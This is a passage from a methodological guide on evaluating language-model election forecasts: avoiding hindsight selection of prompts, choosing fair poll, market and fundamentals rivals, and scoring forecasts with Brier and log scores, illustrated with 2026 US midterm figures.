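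Vote shares have the same problem. FlockVote tested eight neutral versions of its background text, and Harris's share in Pennsylvania ranged from 36.2 to 58.6 percent. If 20 prompts gave shares spread evenly over that range, the shares would be about 1.2 points apart, and a tester who chose the prompt after the election could get within 0.6 points of any result in the range.

Ordinary research choices produce similar variation. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeated a well-known study that used a language model to reproduce answers to a survey about the 2016 US election, using 66 defensible combinations of model, settings, prompt style and background information. The study measured how well the model reproduced the links between answers, such as the link between party and church attendance. The correlation with the human pattern was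 0.72 in the original study and ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across the 53 combinations that gave usable results. A researcher who reported only one combination could make the method look either excellent or poor.

### Fixing the questions

The simplest way to avoid choosing races after the result is to include every seat up for election, even the safe ones. To study close races separately, the tester can use the races that a handicapper rated as toss-ups on the as-of date. This keeps toss-ups that ended in easy wins and leaves out races that became close only later.

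The list of candidates should also come from a source published by the as-of date. As in a live test, the question can ask which party will win to avoid naming a nominee too early. If a runoff is possible, the question can ask who will win the seat after all rounds. If it names a candidate who might withdraw, the resolution rule should count a withdrawal as a loss.

To prevent logical leakage, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the tester could by now confirm every possible answer. This means selecting questions by their deadline instead of the date they settled. A 2026 backtest could ask whether Britain would hold an election before 2025, but not whether it would hold one before 2029, even if an early election had already settled the question. The rule excludes some questions, but few about elections, because most elections have a fixed date.

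### Developing on one election and testing on another

A sound way to choose a prompt and a model is to try as many as needed on one election, then test the chosen pair once on another. Yu and colleagues developed their method on the 2020 election and then ran it on 2024. Their first version gave the model only demographic profiles, the second added the candidates' policies and backgrounds, and the third also had the model infer each voter's ideology first. They scored each version by its average error in the Republican share of the vote.

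| Version, using GPT-4o | Error on 2020 (points) | Error on 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles only | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| Policies and backgrounds added | 15.0 | 26.0 |
| Ideology step added | 5.2 | 3.5 |

Adding the policies improved the simulation's accuracy on 2020 but reduced it on 2024. The ideology step helped on both, which is better evidence that it works. The researchers also reported that the third version's 2024 errors ranged from 6.9 to 14.6 points with three other models. But the 2024 result was public before they finished the paper, so readers have to trust that they ran the second test only once.

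Choosing a model this way can be just as unreliable. Of the four models Kang tested, Qwen3 had the smallest error in South Korea's 2022 presidential election, 2.1 points, and DeepSeek-R1-8B had the largest, 20.7. In the 2024 parliamentary election, DeepSeek was the most accurate, with an error of 1.8 points, while Qwen3 came third and predicted the wrong winner. Qwen3 was the most accurate again in the 2025 presidential election, but its error was 7.1 points. A model's accuracy in one election is therefore a poor guide to which model will do best in the next.

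Choosing a method on some voters and testing it on others from the same election doesn't show whether it would work in a different election. Cummins chose the best configuration on half of the 2016 survey respondents and tested it on the other half, where the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.80. The small drop suggests that the sample was large enough for the choice to carry over to other respondents in that election. In a smaller study of 85 people, the configuration that matched a correlation with an error of 0.003 in one half missed it by 0.381 in the other.

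If the result of the election used for development was in the model's training data, the tester will tend to choose whichever prompt best retrieves it. When Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the 2021 Czech result, the average error was 0.5 points, compared with about 2.5 for their best simulations. Choosing by accuracy would favor the direct question, which would have no such advantage in an election whose result wasn't in the training data. Kang kept South Korea's 2022 local elections out of the data used to train a correction for the simulation, but the language models were released after those elections and may have been trained on the results.

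The development election should therefore also be one the model has not seen, and for the current Claude models only the 2026 midterms qualify. A tester could develop a method on the midterms and then run it live on the 2027 elections for governor in Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi, although three races are a very small test. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, moving the as-of date each time, which also makes it harder for a model to score well by betting heavily on one outcome.

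### Reporting everything that was tried

Finally, the tester should publish the score of every configuration, including those that failed or produced unusable answers. Cummins recommends a specification curve, a chart that ranks every configuration's result and marks the choices behind it. For the 20 prompts, the chart would show a few with six or seven states right and most with three or four, the pattern that guessing would produce.

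As in a live test, the headline result should come from a configuration named in advance. If there was none, the tester can use the median result. Publishing the curve doesn't reveal prompts that the tester tried and deleted. Such omissions are easier to detect if the test software automatically logs every run and its time.

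## Setting up polls, markets and fundamentals models as fair rivals

Even without leakage, a forecast can look good because the tester compared it with a weak rival. Suppose a language model gave Democrats an 80 percent chance of winning the Senate on the eve of the 2026 midterms. Silver Bulletin's final figure was 82 percent, but the model's forecast would look impressive next to Silver Bulletin's August 24 forecast, which Newsweek's *Nate Silver Outlines Which Races Could Decide Control of Senate* (2026) put at 56.8 percent.

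A fair rival forecasts the same event as the language model, at the same moment, from information that the tester declares.

### Same event, same moment, declared information

Forecasts of the same race can be about different events. In Nebraska's 2026 Senate race, Democrats ran no candidate, and the independent Dan Osborn challenged the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts. FiftyPlusOne treats an independent in such a race as belonging to the missing party, so its "Democratic" chance in Nebraska is Osborn's chance of winning. A market contract that paid only if a Democrat won would have been worth almost nothing. In Montana, where an independent ran alongside a Democrat, FiftyPlusOne combined two scenarios, one for each possible main challenger, and weighted them by judgment. Asking whether the Republican will win the seat gives every forecaster the same event to predict in both states.

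Rival forecasts are hard to match to the moment the language model runs, because forecasters update often and news reports rarely give the hour. For Silver Bulletin's chance of a Democratic Senate, Kimmins (2026), in *Nate Silver Makes Bold Senate Call Days Before Election*, reported 79 percent on October 30. Forster (2026), in *Nate Silver Reveals ‘Insane’ Pattern in Final Election Forecasts*, reported 80 percent on Election Day, and Morris lists 82 percent as the final figure. FiftyPlusOne's last House forecast is 98 percent in Morris's grading, but 99 in 100 in the Election Day newsletter quoted in Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026). The best forecasts often differed by no more than that. The tester should copy each number from the forecaster's own page when the language model runs, and save the page.

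Some forecasters publish several versions of a forecast, which makes it easy to compare a language model with a rival that uses the same kind of information. Silver Bulletin publishes three: "Lite" uses only polls, "Classic" adds fundamentals, and "Deluxe" adds the ratings of race handicappers. Ebanks, Katz and King's *ElectIt* also has three versions: one without polls, one with national polls of party preference, and one that adds state and district polls. A tester who gives the language model only polls can compare it with Lite, and one who gives it no polls can compare it with the first ElectIt version.

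Other forecasts mix sources that the tester may want to keep apart. VoteHub's model uses prediction-market prices as an input. Jain objects in *Kalshi crashes the polling party* that traders also read the forecasts, so a model and a market can amplify each other. FiftyPlusOne leaves prices out for this reason. VoteHub argues that markets can capture information that polls and fundamentals miss. That may be true, but VoteHub and Kalshi still aren't independent rivals.

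### From a lead in the polls to a probability

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien objected in Undark to comparing polls, which measure preferences, with markets, which forecast an outcome. Axios' *New Jersey governor's race* (2025) illustrates the difference with a group of voters whose behavior everyone knows. If 51 of them plan to vote for A and 49 for B, a poll showing A ahead by 51 to 49 and a market price for A close to 100 percent are both right.

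Wlezien's objection is a good one against comparisons that use raw polls. The morning after the midterms, Williams (2026) reported in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that markets had largely outperformed late polls at picking the winners of several key races. In that kind of comparison, a poll with the eventual loser one point ahead counts as a miss, even though a one-point lead only means that the race is close. Older findings conflict, perhaps partly for the same reason. According to Ballotpedia, University of Iowa researchers found that market prices beat polls three-fourths of the time between 1988 and 2004, but Wlezien concluded in a 2012 analysis that election markets had done no better than polls since scientific polling began in the 1930s.

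The objection doesn't apply to a forecast built from polls, and a tester can build a simple one. Divide the leader's margin in the polling average by the standard error of that margin, then look up the share of a bell curve that lies below the answer. With a lead of 3 points and a standard error of 5,

chance of winning = Φ(3 ÷ 5) = Φ(0.6) ≈ 73 percent,

where Φ is the function that gives that share. The answer depends heavily on the error the tester assumes:

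| Standard error on the margin | Where it might come from | Chance for a 3-point leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 points | Sampling error of ten polls of 800 people | 99.6% |
| 3.5 points | Sampling error of one poll of 800 people | 80% |
| 5 points | Past errors of polling averages near the vote | 73% |
| 8 points | Past errors months before the vote | 65% |

Sampling error reflects only chance in which people the pollster reached. On the margin between two candidates it is roughly 1 ÷ √*n* for *n* respondents, so it shrinks as polls accumulate. A tester who treated it as the total error in an average of ten polls would expect candidates leading by three points to lose once in 250 races, but they lose far more often.

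The errors that decide elections don't shrink this way. If one party's supporters answer surveys less often, or turnout differs from what pollsters expected, ten polls will miss in the same direction. On the morning of the midterms, Morris estimated that Democrats would hold 54 Senate seats if the polls missed as they had in 2018 and 2022, but 50, one short of a majority, if they missed as they had in recent presidential years.

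The tester should therefore estimate the standard error from comparable past races. For each race, the tester subtracts the result from the polling average the same number of days before the vote, then takes the standard deviation of these differences across races. Published figures often give the average size of the miss instead. If the misses follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, so an average miss of 4 points means a standard error of 5.

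Early forecasts need a larger margin of error because opinion can still change. In *How Our Prediction Really Works*, Sam Wang (2014) accused Nate Silver of confusing a precise snapshot of the polls with a November prediction, which allows for seven more weeks of campaigning. FiftyPlusOne bases the uncertainty in its July forecast on how wrong its method would have been in past Julys. It also shifts its central estimate away from the president's party, which has nearly always lost ground between the summer of a midterm year and the vote. At the end of July 2026, this shift added 1.7 points to the Democrats' expected margin.

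A bell curve may also make upsets in lopsided races look too rare. FiftyPlusOne uses a distribution with fatter tails because its data cover only about ten elections. With ten elections and the same scale of 5 points, the three-point leader's chance of winning falls only from 73 to 72 percent, but the chance for a candidate 15 points behind rises from about 0.1 to 0.7 percent.

The tester must also say which polling average goes into the formula. In early August, Silver Bulletin's ordinary average had Democrats about 6.5 points ahead nationally. The version in its forecast, which adjusts polls of registered voters and all adults to resemble polls of likely voters, had them about 8 points ahead. An adjustment of that size would raise the three-point leader's chance of winning from 73 to 82 percent.

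### Reading a probability from a market

At any moment, a contract has two market prices, the lowest at which a trader offers to sell it (the ask) and the highest at which a trader offers to buy it (the bid). Suppose the ask is $0.78 for "Democrats win the Senate" and $0.25 for "Democrats do not win the Senate". One of the two contracts must pay $1, but buying both costs $1.03. The extra 3 cents are a cost of trading. Dividing by the total removes them and gives an implied probability of 0.78 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 0.76 that Democrats win.

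Another method is to take the midpoint between the bid and the ask. An offer to sell "no" for 0.25 is equivalent to a bid of 0.75 for "yes", so the midpoint is 0.765. The two methods give nearly the same result here but differ more for long shots. If "yes" costs 0.03 and "no" costs 0.99, division gives 2.9 percent and the midpoint gives 2 percent. The tester should choose one method before the election and use it for every race.

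Fees make the price less informative. Fortune (2024) reported that the exchange PredictIt took 10 percent of the profit on winning trades. A buyer at 0.78 who wins then keeps 0.198 of the 0.22 profit, and breaks even only if the chance of winning is 0.78 ÷ (0.78 + 0.198), or 80 percent. A buyer of "no" at 0.25 breaks even if the chance of "no" is 27 percent, which puts "yes" at 73 percent. Traders who put the chance of "yes" between 73 and 80 percent therefore have no reason to trade, so the prices can stay where they are. The statistician Harry Crane calculated an inefficiency of 11.08 percent for PredictIt and 1.33 percent for Polymarket. PredictIt also limited each trader to $850 per market, so a well-informed trader could do little to correct a wrong price.

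Thin trading is a larger problem for individual races. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) counted $133 million in bets on the November congressional races by August 10, an average of about $18,000 for each of the 7,466 markets it examined. One percent of the accounts controlled 68 percent of the midterm betting on Polymarket. In 2012, a single trader on the exchange Intrade placed a third of all bets on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million in two weeks, according to Undark. The economist Rajiv Sethi and colleagues found that in the 2024 election Polymarket did particularly poorly in congressional races compared with statistical models, which they blamed partly on low trading volume.

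High volume doesn't guarantee a good price either. Sethi warns of wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy. Recording the bid, the ask and the amount on offer at each price is better than relying on the last trade, which in a quiet House race may be days old. A tester who plans to exclude thin markets should set the limit in advance, for example a gap of more than 10 cents between bid and ask, and exclude the same races when scoring the language model.

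Markets also tend to overprice underdogs. Wlezien documented this long-shot bias in US elections in 2008. One likely cause is that traders earn little by correcting it. Someone who buys a safe favorite at 97 cents in August ties up the money until November to earn at most 3 cents. A tester can estimate a correction from earlier elections, but fitting it to the election under test would be hindsight selection. The simplest policy is to use the market price and state that it is uncorrected.

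Large misses don't by themselves disqualify a market. In August 2026, Kalshi's traders gave about a 95 percent chance to the candidate who lost a Wisconsin primary. One of the company's founders correctly replied that "5% is not 0%" (Fortune, 2026). On the day of Brazil's presidential election in October, Polymarket gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80 percent chance, but Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article that cites Serbia as another miss. These cases are a good reason for testers not to use the market price in place of the result before the votes are in.

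The time at which the tester records a market price matters most at the end of the campaign. In New York's Democratic mayoral primary of June 2025, Kalshi's traders wavered until the last hours over who would win, according to Axios' *Hot off accurate Mamdani, Trump calls, prediction markets show surprising muscle* (2025). On the day of the 2026 midterms, Polymarket gave Nevada's Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, an 81 percent chance of losing, while Silver Bulletin's model gave him just over 50. Nate Silver suggested that bettors were already using early-voting data and perhaps the day's turnout, which his model did not have. A language model run the night before would not have that information either. If the comparison is about forecasting, the tester should use the last price before the language model's run, and make the final run before the polls open.

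### Fitting a fundamentals model

A modeler builds a fundamentals model from a table with one row for each past election and columns for the result and the factors the modeler thinks drive it. A regression then finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to the past results.

*Generic Ballot Model Gives Democrats Strong Chance to Take Back House* (Abramowitz, April 2025) presents a model simple enough to work through by hand. It uses data from the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022 and has two predictors, the number of seats the president's party is defending and that party's margin in national polls of party preference. Because it includes polls, it is a hybrid rather than a pure fundamentals model. For the House, each seat the party defends adds 0.54 seats to its predicted loss, and each point of polling margin in its favor reduces that loss by 2.6 seats. Republicans were defending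 220 seats, and the model predicts that they lose about 13 if the parties are tied in the polls. With Democrats nine points ahead, as in the last weeks of the 2026 campaign, the predicted loss grows by 9 × 2.6 to about 36. The actual loss appears to be 40 to 45.

Abramowitz's model predicts a number of seats, so the tester also has to convert its prediction to a probability. For the Senate, the model predicted that Republicans would lose five seats, and Democrats needed four. Eleven of its 20 Senate predictions for past midterms fell within two seats of the result, which implies a standard error of about 3.3 seats. The chance that Republicans lose at least four seats is then about two in three. The same calculation for the House, using the tied polls, gives about 90 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because the errors come from the same elections that Abramowitz used to fit the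 weights.

Abramowitz doubted the Senate forecast because the model doesn't account for which states are voting, and almost all of the Republican seats were in states that Trump had won. He thought Democrats would need a lead of close to 10 points to win the Senate. They won it after leading those polls by about nine points, so the outcome is consistent with both the model and his doubts.

Twenty elections is a small sample, and going further back adds elections that may no longer be relevant. Ebanks and colleagues use every result since 1946. Silver Bulletin starts with 1990 for the Senate and 1998 for the House, and still finds that candidate qualities such as experience now count for about half as much as they did over the whole period. FiftyPlusOne lets the weight of each predictor drift from one election to the next. A congressional model has hundreds of races per election to learn from,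 which help it estimate the value of incumbency but are little help in estimating how far the whole country will swing.

Whether an early forecast is a strong rival depends on when the language model ran. Political Science Now's *PS Call for Papers* gives a deadline of July 17, 2026 for the midterm forecasts in a special issue of *PS: Political Science & Politics*. Those forecasts could not use information from the last three and a half months before the election, so a language model that ran in November should beat them. Even a model that ran in September could have read summaries of polls released after the deadline. The July forecasts are strong rivals, however, for a language model that also ran in July. Four months before a vote, polls are sparse and tend to move, and FiftyPlusOne's own forecast puts more weight on fundamentals than on polls. An early forecast is also a cleaner comparison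 because its author could not have copied the later market price.

To compare a fundamentals model fairly with other forecasts made in October, a tester can refit it with that month's values, provided the economic and fundraising figures were public by then. Otherwise, the tester can keep the early forecast in the comparison and show its date.

### The rivals in the 2026 midterms

Morris published the final probabilities of the main forecasters two days after the vote. Democrats won both chambers.

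| Forecaster | Type | Democrats win House | Democrats win Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | Poll-based forecast | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | Poll-based forecast | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | Market | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | Market | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | Poll-based forecast | 92–93% | About even |
| Split Ticket | Poll-based forecast | 92–93% | Below 79% |
| VoteHub | Poll-based forecast that includes market prices | 89% | 52–64% |
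| Decision Desk HQ | Poll-based forecast | 84% | 52–64% |
| Academic forecasts in *PS* | Mixed, made months earlier | All 12 for Democrats | Most for a narrow Republican majority |

Morris gives a range of Senate Brier scores for VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ, and their percentages in the table are back-calculated from that range.

The forecasters agreed about the House and disagreed about the Senate, so the choice of rival matters much more for the Senate. A language model that gave Democrats a 70 percent chance of winning the Senate would have beaten The Economist and lost to both markets. A tester who reported only one of those comparisons could conclude that the model was better or worse than its rival, depending on which comparison they chose.

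The academic forecasts don't fit the table well. *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) describes a collection of 17 studies whose methods range from economic models to betting markets and simulated voters, so it isn't a single fundamentals rival. The count of forecasts also doesn't give a probability, since all twelve House forecasts predict Democratic control but each may have put the chance at 80 percent. To use these studies, the tester would have to take the probability, or the predicted seats and their error, from each one.

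A published range of seats can be enough to estimate a party's chance of a majority. In August, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* gave Democrats a median of 51 Senate seats, the number they needed, with a range of 47 to 55. If the range is meant to contain the result 95 percent of the time, the standard error is about 2 seats and the chance of a majority is about 60 percent. If it is meant to do so only 80 percent of the time, the standard error is about 3 seats and the chance is about 56 percent.

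The rivals' forecasts were also close in individual races. Silver Bulletin's final Senate forecasts differed from Polymarket's prices by an average of 3 points per state. Polymarket was more optimistic about Democrats in Alaska and Missouri and less optimistic in Iowa, Kansas and Maine, where polls had overestimated them in the past. A language model that differs from both by 15 points in most states is making unusual forecasts. If it differs by only 3, it will be hard to tell whether it is better than either.

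### Which rival was ahead, and when

Comparing only the final forecasts is little help in judging accuracy in the months before. In the New York Times analysis of November 6, prediction markets beat the forecasts only near Election Day. By then, according to the passage Political Wire quotes, forecasts and polls had become stale.

Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that the Times scored forecasts for individual races, from 90 days before the election to Election Day, and left out control of the House and Senate. According to Morris, FiftyPlusOne beat the markets and the other forecasters at almost every point before the vote, but the markets beat FiftyPlusOne in the final days. FiftyPlusOne sells its forecasts to subscribers and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in this reading of the Times's work. The passage Political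 Wire quotes makes a weaker claim about the earlier months, that markets "performed no better", which could mean that the difference was too small to matter.

FiftyPlusOne also evaluated its own forecasts the day before the Times published its analysis, with more favorable results. From August 1 to Election Day, its forecast for control of each chamber beat Kalshi's on all 95 days. But this is one result counted 95 times, because FiftyPlusOne was more optimistic about Democrats than Kalshi throughout, and Democrats won. If Republicans had held the House and Senate, the same forecasts would have lost to Kalshi's on all 95 days.

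The race-by-race results are better evidence, although they also share the national swing. Morris reports that in House races the markets had a slight edge for much of the summer and that FiftyPlusOne overtook them in the fall. In Senate races FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on 94 of 95 days. The summer result for House races is surprising because those markets have the least trading, so a statistical model should have had its best chance there.

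Markets have an advantage late in the race because traders can react until voting ends, while a statistical model depends on new polls, which eventually stop. The Nevada price suggests that some of this advantage came from early-voting data, which poll-based forecasts usually ignore. A language model with web search can read the same data, so the market is the harder rival on the last day and should be reported first. For forecasts made a month or more before the vote, the tester should include both a good poll-based forecast and a market, because the 2026 results don't show a clear lead for the market that early.

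### Rivals that are too weak

A stale polling average is the most common weak rival. An average that gives equal weight to every poll from the past month will lag when opinion is moving. FiftyPlusOne instead cuts a poll's weight by about 14 percent for each day of age in the last two weeks, so a week-old poll counts for about a third of a new one. Another simple correction is to shift old polls by the change in national polls since their interviews. If Democrats have gained 2 points nationally in three weeks, FiftyPlusOne adds 2 points to the Democrat in a three-week-old poll, while Silver Bulletin adds only part of the change.

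A tester who relies on published polling averages can also miss races. FiftyPlusOne shows an average only for races with at least three polls from two pollsters. The races left out are mostly safe for one party, but if the tester scores only the language model on them, the average scores for the model and the polls will cover different sets of races. For races without polls, the tester can use the national polls plus the seat's partisan lean, which is how Silver Bulletin defines its "simple fundamentals".

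Comparing a model's forecast with a market price from a week earlier is a harder mistake to notice. Suppose the price of a Senate candidate's win is 60 cents on October 27 and 80 cents on November 2, and a language model that reads the news on November 2 gives the candidate a 78 percent chance. If the candidate wins, the model scores much better than the October 27 price but slightly worse than the November 2 price. A tester can make this mistake by accident by downloading a weekly price history or using the last trade in a quiet market. In a calm week, the mistake has little effect. For example, Silver Bulletin's Senate figure rose by only three points between October 30 and its last update.

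A single poll is a poor substitute for "the polls". If ten polls each survey 800 people in a state where one candidate truly leads by 3 points, each poll has about a one in five chance of showing the wrong leader through sampling error alone, and there is about an 89 percent chance that at least one will. A writer who wants to show that a model beat the polls can therefore almost always find a poll that it beat. Real polls differ even more, because some firms consistently lean 1 to 4 points toward one party, and FiftyPlusOne finds that polls paid for by campaigns and partisan groups overstate the sponsor's side by about 2 points.

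The way a tester converts polls into probabilities can make them a weaker rival. A standard error of 1 point makes the polls overconfident in narrow leaders, so they score badly whenever one loses. A standard error of 15 points gives a probability of about 50 percent in every close race. Either choice makes it easier for the language model to win. The sealed plan should therefore state the standard error and the source of the past errors, and the published results should include a second value to show whether the ranking depends on it.

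## Scoring the forecasts

A scoring rule turns the probabilities that the model and its rivals give for the same races into scores the tester can compare. Some common rules give a forecaster a reason to report something other than an honest probability.

### Rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if no answer has a better expected score than the forecaster's honest probability, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that a candidate has probability *q* of winning but reports *p*. The expected score is

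*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* = *q*. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its honest probability.

The score squares the gap between probability and outcome so that forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If it used the absolute gap instead, a forecaster who believed in a 70 percent chance would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting 70 percent and 0.30 from reporting 100 percent. Because lower scores are better, the forecaster would gain by claiming certainty.

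Counting correct calls has a milder fault: it isn't strictly proper. A forecaster who believes in a 70 percent chance expects the same number of correct calls from reporting 51, 70 or 99 percent, and so gains nothing by reporting 70. The count also ignores differences between probabilities on the same side of 50 percent. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares Polymarket's prices on the day before the vote with the forecasts of the company's own panel, whom it calls Superforecasters. In Iowa the panel gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, 52 percent and Polymarket gave him 43. Turek won, so the panel gets one more correct call than Polymarket. In Ohio the gap was wider, 85 percent against 74 for the Democrat who won, but both get a correct call.

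The other widely used strictly proper rule is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. (Some papers drop the minus sign, so that higher is better.) It differs from the Brier score mainly in how much a confident mistake costs:

| Probability given to the eventual loser | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
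| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score and the log score can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose ten races have clear favorites and nine of them win. A forecaster who gave every favorite 99 percent has an average Brier score of 0.098, slightly better than the 0.100 of one who gave every favorite 80 percent. But the first forecaster's average log score is clearly worse, 0.47 against 0.36. The log score should matter more to anyone who would treat a 99 percent race as settled.

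Language models sometimes answer 0 or 100 percent, and one such miss makes the average log score infinite. The usual fix is to cap every forecast, for instance at 1 and 99 percent. The cap should be set in the sealed plan and apply to the rival forecasts too. Paleka and colleagues show that if some questions are settled wrongly, a capped forecast can get a better log score than the honest one, and they note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled markets wrongly or in disputed ways. This is a small problem for elections with certified results, as long as the resolution rule covers independents and runoffs.

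### The 2026 chamber forecasts

Democrats finished with 56 Senate seats, counting two senators who caucus with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). The table scores the main final forecasts of a Democratic majority, along with the polling company Focaldata's final forecast of 67 percent, from *US midterm elections 2026*. The last column gives the score each forecast would have had if Republicans had kept the Senate.

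| Forecast | Chance of Democratic Senate | Brier score | Log score | Brier score if Republicans had won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | 82% | 0.032 | 0.20 | 0.672 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 79% | 0.044 | 0.24 | 0.624 |
| Polymarket | 76% | 0.058 | 0.27 | 0.578 |
| Kalshi | 75.5% | 0.060 | 0.28 | 0.570 |
| Focaldata | 67% | 0.109 | 0.40 | 0.449 |
| A coin flip, roughly The Economist's forecast | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

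As with any single event, this ranking only reflects which forecast gave the winner the highest probability. It would have reversed if Republicans had won, and it can't show whether 82 percent was a better judgment than 76. If the true chance was 76 percent, as Polymarket forecast, Silver Bulletin's 82 percent still had a 76 percent chance of getting the better score. The log scores also show how little one result weighs. The difference between 0.69 and 0.20 means that a Democratic majority was 1.64 times as likely under Silver Bulletin's forecast as under a coin flip. It was only 1.08 times as likely under Silver Bulletin's forecast as under Polymarket's.

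The House forecasts are even harder to separate. Morris ranks FiftyPlusOne first with a score of 0.0003 and Decision Desk HQ last with 0.026, but concedes that very small differences in modeling could have changed which forecast came first. Rounding is enough to change the order. Focaldata's 99 percent scores 0.0001, and FiftyPlusOne also published its final figure as 99 percent.

Properness also doesn't guarantee that an honest forecast has the best chance of ranking first. Suppose Democrats have a 75 percent chance of winning, and twenty models forecast 75 percent while another forecasts 99. The last model has the worse expected Brier score, 0.245 against 0.188, but it ranks first whenever Democrats win, which is three times in four. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers for the best chance of winning instead of the most accurate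 ones. A language model can benefit without any such intention, because among many models with different biases, the one that happened to lean hardest toward the winning party will look best.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Two forecasters can get the same average Brier score for different reasons. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

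To compute the three components of the Brier score, the tester groups the races by the probability the forecaster stated. Calibration error (which papers often call reliability) is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Both averages weight the groups by size. Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the overall frequency, and no forecaster can change it.

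Suppose a model gives Democrats an 80 percent chance in each of 50 races, of which they win 40, and a 30 percent chance in each of another 50, of which they win 20. The first group is perfectly calibrated and the second is off by 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Democrats win 60 percent of all the races, and the win rate in each group differs from that by 20 points, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.205.

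Li and colleagues report this split for a Claude Opus model that answered Polymarket questions from memory. On questions from after the training cutoff, the calibration error was 0.012, the resolution 0.034 and the uncertainty 0.215, for a score of 0.193. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.181. The model's main weakness was that it could barely tell likely events from unlikely ones, which no adjustment of its probabilities would fix.

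Readers often confuse good calibration with a low Brier score. Morris's scorecard for the midterms makes this mistake, writing that a perfectly calibrated FiftyPlusOne would score 0. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70 percent to every favorite is right 70 percent of the time and averages

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Only a forecaster who was certain about every race and always right would score 0. The scorecard also gives 0.25 as the score for random guessing, but that is the score for answering 50 percent every time. Calling each race with certainty by flipping a coin would average 0.5. The explanation doesn't affect the scores Morris lists, but a reader who believed it would take an average of 0.09 as a sign of poor calibration, when a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get that average on a list of 90 percent favorites.

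Calibration alone is also a poor guide to usefulness. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). A forecaster who gave the Democrat a 59 percent chance in every district would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have distinguished one district from another.

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which the better forecaster looks worse on a calibration chart. One of 100 cardinals will become pope, and there is a separate question about each cardinal. Someone who gives everyone 1 percent is perfectly calibrated. Someone better informed gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5 percent to each of the other 95. One in five of the front-runners wins, so the 10 percent forecasts look 10 points too low, and none of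 the 0.5 percent forecasts comes true. Proper scores still rank the better-informed forecaster first. That forecaster's average Brier score is 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the other, because the gain in resolution is larger than the loss in calibration. The closest equivalent in elections is a crowded primary.

### Safe seats

Most House seats are safe, and every competent forecaster gets them right. Suppose the favorites win all 400 safe seats, and the other 35 races are close. Forecaster A knows which seats are safe but gives each candidate 50 percent in every close race. Forecaster B also has insight into the close races. Forecaster C has the same insight as B but gives the favorites in safe seats only 90 percent, as a cautious language model might.

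| Forecaster | Average Brier score, 400 safe seats | 35 close races | All 435 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.012 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.021 |

The difference of 0.10 between A and B in the close races shrinks to 0.008 over all the seats. Counting correct calls hides it even more. If A gets half of the 35 close races right and B gets 28, their overall accuracy is about 96 and 98 percent. C scores worst overall, although it easily beats A in the close races. C's penalty is fair because 90 percent is too low for a safe seat, but the overall ranking would mislead someone who wanted to know which forecaster forecasts competitive races well.

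A skill score removes much of the distortion by comparing the model with a stated reference:

skill = 1 − (model's average score ÷ reference's average score).

With A as the reference, B has a skill of 40 percent both in the close races and across all 435. C also has 40 percent in the close races, but −5 percent overall because its forecasts for the other races are worse than A's.

The skill score then depends on the reference forecast. Even A has a skill of 92 percent against a reference that gives 50 percent in every race, just from identifying the safe seats. Li and colleagues use a less generous reference, which always forecasts the share of "yes" outcomes among the questions being scored. That is useful for mixed questions, but it still contains no information about individual races, and in a live test nobody would have that share before the vote. For elections, the reference should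 be a poll-based forecast or a market price from the same moment as the forecast being scored.

Skill scores also help when the questions change. In Li and colleagues' test, the Opus model's score improved from 0.207 on questions from before the cutoff to 0.193 on later ones, but the uncertainty also fell, from 0.233 to 0.215. Relative to the constant forecast, its skill was 11 percent on the earlier questions and 10 percent on the later ones.

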